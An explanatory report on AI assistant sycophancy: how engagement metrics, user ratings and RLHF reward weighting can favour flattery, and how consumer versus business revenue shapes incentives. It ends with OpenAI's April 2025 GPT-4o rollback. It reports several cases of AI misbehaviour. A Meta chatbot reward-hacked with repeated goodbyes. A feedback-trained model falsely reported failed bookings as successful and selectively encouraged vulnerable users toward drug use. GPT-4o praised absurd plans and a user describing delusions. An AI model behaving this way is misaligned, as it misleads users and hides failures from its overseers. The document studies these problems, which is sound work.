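# Consumer Engagement Metrics and Business Demand for Candor in AI Assistants

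## Sycophancy, candor and who pays for AI assistants

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a language model, which its developer trains first on a very large body of text and then to give answers that people find useful. Individuals use these assistants free or for a monthly fee. Businesses buy the same models for their staff and build them into their own software. A common view is that individuals reward assistants for agreeing with them, while businesses reward assistants for pointing out mistakes they need to know about.

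Suppose a user wants to leave a salaried job and put $60,000 of savings into a business selling a monthly box of cheese from local farms. The plan, pasted into the chat, sets a price of $40 a box, of which $34 covers cheese, packing and postage. The user expects to spend $45 on advertising for each new subscriber and to keep the average subscriber for four months, and asks what the assistant thinks. The assistant could praise the idea and the user's courage, mention the growing interest in local food, and offer to help choose a name. Or it could point out that four boxes at $6 profit each bring in $24, so after advertising the business would lose $21 on the average subscriber, and would lose money faster as it grew. Subscribers would have to stay eight months to cover the cost of advertising. The assistant could then advise the user to keep the job until something in those numbers changes.

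Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user where an independent judgment would not. Praise for a sound plan is not sycophantic, because it is a correct assessment. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual research definition in similar terms, calling a model sycophantic if it adapts its output to please users even when the result is flawed or incorrect. The paper also points out that the word, which goes back to Athenian accusers who brought false charges for personal gain, implies a schemer with a motive. A language model can flatter without a motive, simply because training made flattering answers more likely.

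The line between sycophancy and personalization is harder to draw, and Batzner and colleagues consider it unsettled, but in the cheese case one can see where it should be. Explaining what a profit margin is to a user who mentions never having run a business is acceptable personalization. But if the assistant judges the same figures more favorably because the user mentions having already told the whole family, it has let the user's hopes change its judgment of the plan.

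Candor means telling users what they need to know, including unwelcome facts, disagreement and the assistant's own failures. It overlaps with accuracy but requires more. If the user had asked only for the profit margin on a box, "fifteen percent" would be accurate but would omit the one fact that should stop the user from resigning. A frank warning can also be wrong, for example if the assistant misread the postage costs. Candor doesn't require rudeness. An assistant that called the plan childish without giving a reason would hurt the user and tell them nothing. It could be kind and fully candid by saying that the links with local farmers are a real asset and that the business as planned loses $21 a customer. If the user had attached a spreadsheet with two sheets and the assistant could open only one, a candid assistant would mention this before giving any verdict.

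### What developers can measure

Developers with hundreds of millions of users can't read every conversation to judge who got good advice, so they rely on engagement metrics, which measure how much people like and use a product. Some metrics come from opinions, which users give by clicking a thumbs-up button under an answer or choosing between two answers shown side by side. Others come from behavior, such as how long people spend in the app and how often they return. Retention is the share of users who come back within a set period, such as a day or a week.

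Developers get these measures quickly. The would-be cheese seller can tap thumbs-up within seconds, and by the next evening the developer can tell whether that person came back. If the business fails, that happens months later and outside the app, where engagement metrics don't record it. The metrics still have some value, because people also return to an assistant that solved their problem. But a developer can't tell from retention alone whether people came back for that reason or because they enjoyed the compliments.

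Developers run A/B tests to find out whether a product change moves a metric. They give different versions to random groups of users and compare the groups' behavior. Suppose 100,000 people get the current assistant and another 100,000 get a candidate replacement, and 41.0% of the first group return the next day against 41.6% of the second. Because users were assigned at random, the groups should otherwise be alike, and with groups this large, chance alone would produce a gap of that size in fewer than one trial in a hundred. The developer can be fairly confident that the new version brings more people back. The test doesn't show why they return, or how the new version affects anything the developer chose not to measure.

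Unlike an A/B test, which compares finished versions, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model produces answers, the answers are scored, and the model is adjusted toward higher scores. Over many thousands of rounds, this score, called the reward signal, makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The procedure is the same whatever the score measures. On a programming task, the developer can run the code and reward answers that pass the tests. A question like the one about the cheese business has no such check, so developers often rely on people's opinions. They collect preference data, which are records of which of two answers people chose, and use them to train a scorer that predicts which answers people would pick. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Batzner and colleagues write that models trained this way learn to optimize for human approval,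 which isn't necessarily the same as being truthful or helpful.

Users' reactions can shape an assistant both as part of the score used in training and as the result of the test used to decide whether to release a new version. They played both roles in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

Batzner and colleagues found five ways researchers had tried to measure sycophancy. In one, researchers ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and check whether the model abandons it. In another, they give the model a made-up biography of the user and check whether its opinions shift toward that person's presumed views. None of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive such answers. A high score on one of these tests is good evidence that a model gives way under pressure, but researchers would need a different kind of experiment to learn whether users notice this and whether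 they like it.

### Who pays, and who judges the answer

Assistants earn money in four main ways, and the person who judges the answer is not always the person who pays for it.

The person who pays for an individual subscription is also the one who judges the assistant. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research profile of the company, lists Claude Pro at $20 a month and the larger Max plans at $100 and $200. Each month the subscriber decides whether to keep the subscription, mostly on personal impression. That impression may be well founded if, for instance, the subscriber writes software for a living and sees at once whether the code runs. It is much less reliable if the subscriber is asking about a business that doesn't exist yet.

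Advertising separates the roles of user and payer. OpenAI has introduced ads in ChatGPT's free tier and in Go, a cheaper paid plan. Users pay little or nothing, and advertisers pay to reach people who are likely to buy. An advertiser has no particular reason to care whether the advice beside the ad was good, as long as people keep coming back and seeing the ad. Anthropic has stayed out of this market. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no sign of advertising, sponsored answers or plans for either in the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 for its stock-market listing.

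Employers buy workplace seats, usually at a price per employee per month. Claude's standard Team seats cost $20 to $25, according to Sacra, and large organizations pay for seats plus usage. The organization that pays is therefore separate from the employee who talks to the assistant. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 people, and whoever signed that contract will never see most of the conversations. That buyer has to judge the assistant from trials, usage figures, the quality of the work, and what employees report. Those reports partly reflect individual taste, since an employee can enjoy flattery at work as much as at home. The cost per person can also be modest. Rijo (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that office users of Claude's enterprise plan who don't write code average under $75 a month.

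The fourth route is the API, the interface through which businesses build a developer's model into their own software. They usually pay by use, counted in tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. Sacra gives the price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million tokens the customer sends and $20 per million the model writes. An agent, a model that works through a long task by itself, may call on the model many times before it finishes, so the bill grows with the amount of work rather than the number of people. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, describes a typical buyer. The design-software company Figma chose Claude to power Figma Make, which turns typed instructions into working prototypes, because it was impressed by the code Claude produced. A buyer like Figma can test rival models before committing, but its customers are the ones who type the instructions.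 A company that builds a companionship app or a homework helper on the same API may track thumbs-ups and return visits just as a consumer developer does, even though the model's developer records the money as business revenue.

Retention also means something different for business customers. In an analyst note on Anthropic, PitchBook (2026) writes that retention depends on behavior at consumer-weighted AI companies but on contracts at Anthropic. A consumer can stop using an assistant without telling anybody. For business accounts, analysts track how much last year's customers spend this year. Sacra puts that figure for Anthropic at about 900%, meaning customers spent nine times what they spent the year before. This also measures use, because a developer paid by the token earns more when customers use more tokens, whether or not they needed them all.

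### Where the revenue comes from

OpenAI has by far the larger audience. It told investors that revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Yahoo Finance that about half came from consumers and half from businesses, according to a Chinese-language report by 孙 (2026), *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. Friar added that business revenue had doubled in a single quarter while consumer revenue grew by 20%. Those growth rates imply that businesses supplied only a little over a third of the previous quarter's revenue of about $6.7 billion, so the even split is very new.

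The same report puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, a figure OpenAI gave in October, with about 100 million of them paying. Roughly eleven in twelve weekly users pay nothing, though their ratings and return visits can count in the metrics as paying users' do. Advertising to them is still a small business. By the end of August, when the advertising product was less than 200 days old, it had reached a rate of $1 billion a year. That is around 2% of the whole company's revenue rate a month later, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) gives as about $50 billion a year.

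Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI, from a much smaller audience. Its revenue was $17 billion in the same quarter, as Nolan (2026) reported from the company's amended prospectus in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Gemini.

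Businesses probably supply at least three-quarters of Anthropic's revenue, compared with about half of OpenAI's. Analysts at PitchBook and EMARKETER both put Anthropic's share at 80% in June 2026, before its prospectus was public. The figures Sacra has since drawn from the prospectus don't confirm that estimate, because they divide revenue by how customers pay. Metered use accounted for 79% in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions for 21%, but the subscriptions include workplace plans as well as individual ones. Account size is a better guide. About 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year supplied 74% of revenue, and hardly any individuals spend that much on an assistant for private use. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, presumably a mix of individuals and small firms. The five largest customers alone account for about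 a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and buyers of that size can make a complaint heard without using a thumbs-down button.

The consumer and business markets also overlap in the product itself, where a freelancer on a $20 plan and an analyst at a bank may be using the same model. According to Kahn, Anthropic says most of its individual users come to Claude for work and productivity. In September 2026, the company began merging its chat assistant with Cowork, its agent for office tasks.

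### The claim in two halves

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that revenue shapes an assistant's character. He told Kahn that companies focused on consumers tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make products addictive. He said businesses "value trust and reliability," and he thinks that selling to them aligns Anthropic's incentives around safety with those of its customers. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, so this is also a sales argument. His claim is also about reliability, which does not guarantee candor, because an assistant can reliably do exactly what its user asks and never mention that the request was a mistake.

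The claim is that consumer signals pull assistants toward sycophancy and business demand pulls them toward candor. The first part requires people to reward flattering answers over candid ones, through their ratings or how often they return, and developers to let those rewards influence which models they train and release. The second part requires business buyers to want unwelcome truths from an assistant, to be able to tell whether they are getting them, and to move their spending accordingly. The amounts must be large enough to change a model that a billion other people may also be using.

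## How user ratings become part of training

Suppose the would-be cheese seller gets the flattering answer and taps thumbs-up. The tap adds one record to a very large collection, and the assistant changes only after the developer turns many such records into a score and trains a model to raise it. Meta published an unusually full account of this process in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes training a model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people give to answers from the company's chatbot, Meta AI.

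### From a click to a score

Meta AI users can leave a heart on an answer by pressing and holding it and then picking the reaction. About one answer in a thousand gets a heart. Hearts are most common where people treat the chatbot as a companion, ask for recommendations or want help with personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation on a friendly note. Each training record contains up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 if the answer got a heart or 0 if it didn't. The record doesn't include the user's reason, so a 1 may mean that the answer was correct or that it was kind. Most of the zeros come from people who didn't react, including people who got what they needed.

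Han and colleagues assembled a million of these records, chosen so that a tenth had hearts, and used them to train a scorer. The scorer is a language model modified to estimate the probability that a user would leave a heart. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it ranked the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten past versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live A/B tests. A developer with such a scorer can predict whether a new version will please people before anyone has used it.

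Developers more often train scorers on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The standard formula for this goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are the two answers, P is the probability that a person chooses A over B, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the scorer gives them. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), where t is any number and e is about 2.718, turns the difference between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If people picked the flattering answer in 60 of every 100 similar pairs, the scorer would learn to give flattery a lead of about 0.4, regardless of why they picked it.

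A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, with no second answer for comparison, so Han and colleagues trained their scorer on the labels one at a time. To test how this affected accuracy, they split up the pairs in a public dataset and trained a scorer on the separate answers. It was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the intact pairs.

### How the scores combine

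Approval is normally one score among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists others, including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for its models. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

R = Σ w_k r_k = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_n r_n

An answer's total reward, R, is the sum (Σ) of its scores on n signals, each multiplied by the weight that the developer gives that signal. The score on signal k is r_k and the weight is w_k, where k runs from 1 to n.

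Suppose, for illustration, that the candid answer about the cheese business scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, and the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and correctness has weight 1 − w, the candid answer's total is 0.9 − 0.4w and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.3w. At w = 0.2, the candid answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.66. The totals are equal when w is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Above that, the flattering answer scores higher, for example 0.75 to 0.70 at w = 0.5.

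A lead of 0.05 sounds too small to matter, but training can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the usual setup, in which the developer rewards high scores but penalizes the model for straying too far from how it behaved before. Under ideal conditions such training ends here:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(βR) / Z

The symbol β stands for how hard the training pushes toward high rewards, and Z scales the new probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose that before training the model flattered the cheese seller 20% of the time and was candid the other 80%. With approval's weight at 0.5, training raises flattery to about 40% at β = 20 and about 83% at β = 60. With the weight at 0.4, the candid answer's reward is higher by 0.02, and training at β = 60 instead cuts flattery to 7%.

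Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version of this. When training optimizes only weakly for reward, it increases agreement with users' false beliefs if agreeing answers receive higher rewards than corrections on average. A model that almost never agreed with a false belief before training will hardly change, because there are so few agreeing answers to reinforce. In their experiments, reward gaps of this kind were common and shifted the model's behavior in every configuration they tried.

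In Meta's experiment with a real approval signal, Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They gave each scorer its own set of prompts instead of using the simple sum. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training pushed it toward the highest-scoring one. They then compared the versions in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

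Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. Because hearts are rare, the larger gain amounts to 28 more per 100,000 answers. The gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The average helpfulness score fell by about 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one.

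The chatbot also said goodbye more often. Answers containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart, presumably because people leave hearts at the end of a chat. In the version with the heaviest weight, their share of all answers rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. In some conversations, that version said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't left. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

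Han and colleagues found that the heart scorer was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so any pressure on the chatbot to be right had to come from the other signals. They didn't test whether the chatbot agreed with false claims more often.

### What a rating can and can't tell a developer

People who rate answers are a self-selected group. A user who resents a candid answer may well give it a thumbs-down. Another user may read the same answer, check the numbers, drop the plan and save $60,000 without ever thinking to rate the answer.

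Users who rate an answer usually do so right away. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that immediate ratings work for requests whose success is visible at once, such as working code, but fail for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. Even when developers hear of later regret or progress, they find it hard to connect to any one answer, so they train on the signals that are plentiful and immediate. Users also often can't check the answers they rate, since many asked because they didn't know the answer.

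There is still a good case for using ratings, because a developer that ignored them would miss many real failures. OpenAI, which added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to training in its April 2025 update, says a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong." A user knows whether the code crashed or the assistant ignored an instruction, and a paid rater working from guidelines may not. At Meta, when the share of thumbs-down feedback on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 7% lower. This is a correlation, though Han and colleagues controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. They also found that factual answers often got hearts when users took them to be correct, and that scores for hearts and helpfulness generally rose together.

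A model can avoid a thumbs-down either by fixing a failure or by hiding it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with language models playing the users. In one scenario, the user asks for a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it admitted the error. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on repeated rounds of such ratings. Instead of admitting the error, the model learned to say that failed bookings had gone through, or to question whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

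In another scenario, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Most real people probably wouldn't do that, so the researchers reduced the share of users who rewarded encouragement to 2%. The model still learned to identify those users from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the background didn't describe them as gullible. The model's scores on standard sycophancy tests didn't change after training, because those tests contained nothing to trigger the behavior.

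The tested remedies helped only in part. Adding safety data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training set. When a second model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but then learned to talk users out of booking.

No real people took part in the experiments, which used small models from 2024 and scenarios where the researchers expected trouble. The results show that training on ratings can lead a model to deceive a small minority of users without visibly changing its average behavior, though they don't measure how often commercial assistants do this.

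### Whether people's choices reward agreement

Ratings can produce sycophancy only if people favor agreeable answers often enough for a scorer to pick up the pattern. The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly at Anthropic. The team took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from those features. The model was right on 71.3% of pairs it hadn't seen.

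Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points, so the preference for agreement was modest.

Sharma and colleagues also examined the scorer that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and used the scorer to compare a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and a truthful answer that didn't. When the truthful answer was a bare correction, the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing answers, which were the most polished of thousands of attempts, while the corrections gave no explanation. When the truthful answer explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, though on the hardest misconceptions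 the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the truthful explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A developer can therefore reduce the problem by training assistants to explain their corrections, but not where raters can't tell which answer is right.

Using this scorer had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, including the tendency to give more favorable feedback on work that the user claimed to like. Other kinds decreased when the researchers had an earlier model write up to 32 answers and kept the one the scorer rated highest. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

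A large recent study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), seems to weaken the case against human raters. The researchers had a language model judge both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 answers. The researchers then applied it to three public datasets of people's choices. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

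| Dataset | Who chose | All comparisons | User's factual claim was valid | User's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users voting on an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, people slightly favored the more agreeable answer, often in cases where agreement was right. In the third dataset, annotators slightly preferred answers that challenged an invalid moral claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models flattery because they like it. They add that a scorer might learn to reward agreement in general even from cases where agreement was appropriate.

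Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three datasets to a thumbs-up button, because its voters choose the answers they personally like. Their preference for agreement was strongest on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, which presumably include a user's one-sided account of a quarrel. It also rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, while among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. This fits the idea that people judge less strictly when the answer is about themselves. But the evidence comes from one dataset, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no models on these choices.

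Developers can also have a language model grade the answers instead of people, but the written criteria can bring the same bias back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading criteria for 20 values that sound harmless, including empathy and social harmony. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views." A small model trained to satisfy such criteria agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% after training on criteria that favored the opposite values. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they expected them to cause trouble. Among 20 values picked at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

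The largest effect the researchers found involved no training. Many assistants keep a profile of the user and add it to the conversation. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Every model showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were invented and the prompts were designed to tempt the models, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are to profiles, not how much profiles increase sycophancy in ordinary use. Still, a developer that removed all bias toward agreement from its ratings could bring some of the sycophancy back by adding a memory feature.

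### What warmth does to accuracy

Meta's hearts mainly changed the chatbot's tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether tone can be changed without affecting accuracy. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbots' answers rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the result. They then asked the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers.

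The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general trivia. It was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the 7.4-point average.

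The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals and sometimes better, so the damage didn't come from retraining itself. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

The researchers' warmth training included validating language, which is already close to agreement. A developer might manage to train for kindness without validating language. But Meta's scorer rewarded whatever got hearts, and people gave hearts to encouraging answers. Nobody has yet trained a model on hearts and then counted its factual errors.

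### A reward that doesn't use ratings

Some researchers are trying to correct the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty for agreement that stops sycophancy from rising during training. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses no human ratings, relying instead on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check.

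In this method, respondents give their own answer and guess how everyone else will answer. They earn a reward if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The reasoning is that people who sincerely hold an opinion take it as a sign that others hold it too, so they should expect it to be more common than the group predicts and expect to earn more by reporting it than by giving another answer.

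Mytsyk and colleagues replaced the survey's respondents with 64 answers that one model gives to the same true/false question, after a user has pressed an opinion on it. Each answer comes with a prediction of the percentage that will say "true." Its score is:

u = log(s / g) + P

Here u is the reward, log is the natural logarithm, s is the share of the group that gave the same answer, and g is the geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share. P scores the prediction that came with the answer. It is zero if the prediction was exact and negative otherwise.

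Suppose the user insists that a false claim is true. Of the 64 answers, 40 say "false" and 24 say "true," and each comes with a prediction of an even split. "False" is more common than predicted, at 62.5% rather than 50%, so log(s / g) is +0.22 for "false" and −0.29 for "true." Each answer also loses 0.03 for its inaccurate prediction. Training then makes "false" more likely, though nobody has told the model that "false" is correct.

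Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and in a large enough group of answers, an answer that just follows the user scores lower on average than one that reports the model's own belief. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will reduce sycophancy. If the model follows the user in all 64 answers and predicts that it will, every answer scores zero and the model learns nothing. The method also rewards reporting what the model believes, which may be wrong.

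The method worked well on SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. After training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 4% of the test questions, down from 23%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The prediction, P, was essential. When the researchers left it out and rewarded only the surprisingly common answers, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything.

Results on four other small models were weaker. Three barely changed on the true/false test. The fourth improved, but the researchers had to choose by hand which stage of its training to keep, because it too later began giving the same answer to every question. All five models held their positions longer when users kept pushing back, though for two of them the gain was too small to rule out chance.

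An older method, which trains the model on examples where the user's opinion doesn't affect the correct answer, cut SmolLM3-3B's rate of changed answers to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation. It needs correct answers to train on, so the new method is mainly useful where a developer doesn't have them. Advice about a cheese business is one such case, but every test so far has required the model to choose between two fixed options.

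## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI admitted the mistake in a short post on April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and published a longer account of how it had trained and tested the update on May 2. In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported on what happened inside the company in a New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

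### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's engineers usually test many small changes separately, then combine the promising ones into a single model and evaluate it. The candidate changes for the April update included better use of user feedback, fresher data, and improvements to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial on its own. The update also added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

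The engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on a small share of users. The best performer was known inside the company as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, a former Dropbox and Instacart product employee who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, recalled that this was controversial. Colleagues were used to judging their work by how impressive its demonstrations were, he said, and didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the share of people returning each day or week had become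 an important measure of success.

HH also had to get through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check," in which experienced staff talk to a model at length and judge whether it behaves as intended. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and too effusive in its praise of users. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

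OpenAI described a vaguer warning. According to the company, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't been told to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. If the employees are right, the team responsible for the model's tone had already identified the problem as sycophancy before release.

The other checks gave OpenAI little reason to stop the release. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions to test a model's personality and its ability in subjects such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, such as people seeking help with an attack. OpenAI also tested answers to sensitive questions about suicide and health. It had some tests for made-up facts and deception, but used them mainly to track progress.

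None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had known about the risk. The Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, included one against flattering users, and staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Employees were working on a sycophancy test, but it wasn't ready, while Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI later described the decision as a choice between good test results and the subjective doubts of a few experts. It released HH because users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and has since called this "the wrong call."

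Anyone in favor of release could point to a preference for HH's answers and a higher rate of daily return. The Model Behavior team had no sycophancy test, so it had no comparable figure for how often HH flattered people or how much worse it was than the current model. OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle, so a complaint about its tone may not have seemed serious enough to delay improvements in science and coding.

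In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, attributes the decision to professional habit. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release. He argues that researchers build their careers on raising measurable scores, and with so many scores, they can easily forget that none of them measures the actual problem.

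Lambert doesn't think OpenAI set out to make ChatGPT flattering so that people would use it more. Leading staff who train model behavior at several AI companies had told Lambert that they weren't considering retention. This was in May 2025, six months before the Times reported on HH's return rates. Both accounts can be true. The people training the model may never have thought about retention, but OpenAI compared the finished versions partly by how many users came back, which favored a version that kept people talking.

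Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for about 72 hours during its leadership crisis in November 2023, saw this as a problem for the whole industry. In a post quoted by VentureBeat (2025), Shear called sycophancy "the inevitable result" of using A/B tests to shape a model's personality. "Inevitable" seems too strong, because OpenAI's testers noticed the problem and the company could have listened to them. But Shear is right that A/B testing can select a sycophantic model even if no one wants one.

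### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on X that it had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality. The official release note, quoted in BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*, listed better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better decisions about what to remember, and subtle changes that made the model "more proactive" in guiding conversations. The note didn't mention that OpenAI had begun rewarding answers that drew a thumbs-up.

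Users began complaining almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential." Another pitched a gag business selling "shit on a stick." ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it, according to VentureBeat. A third asked for an IQ estimate in deliberately misspelled, ungrammatical English, and ChatGPT estimated 130 to 145, which would be higher than about 98% of people.

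The most alarming reply was to a test message from an account that often criticizes AI. The account posed as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family, who they believed was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT thanked the user for trusting it and added, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

People wrote most of these prompts to expose the model's flattery, so the screenshots show how extreme it could get, but not how often it got that extreme. Ordinary users noticed the flattery too. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025), the journalist Sharon Goldman reports that when she asked ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline, it called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer." She admits she enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

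OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and had decided by Sunday, April 27, that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation. This was a stopgap that could take effect at once but left the trained model unchanged. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the wording from before and after the change. According to Pliny, the old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and the new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." This account fits a post by Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, saying that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

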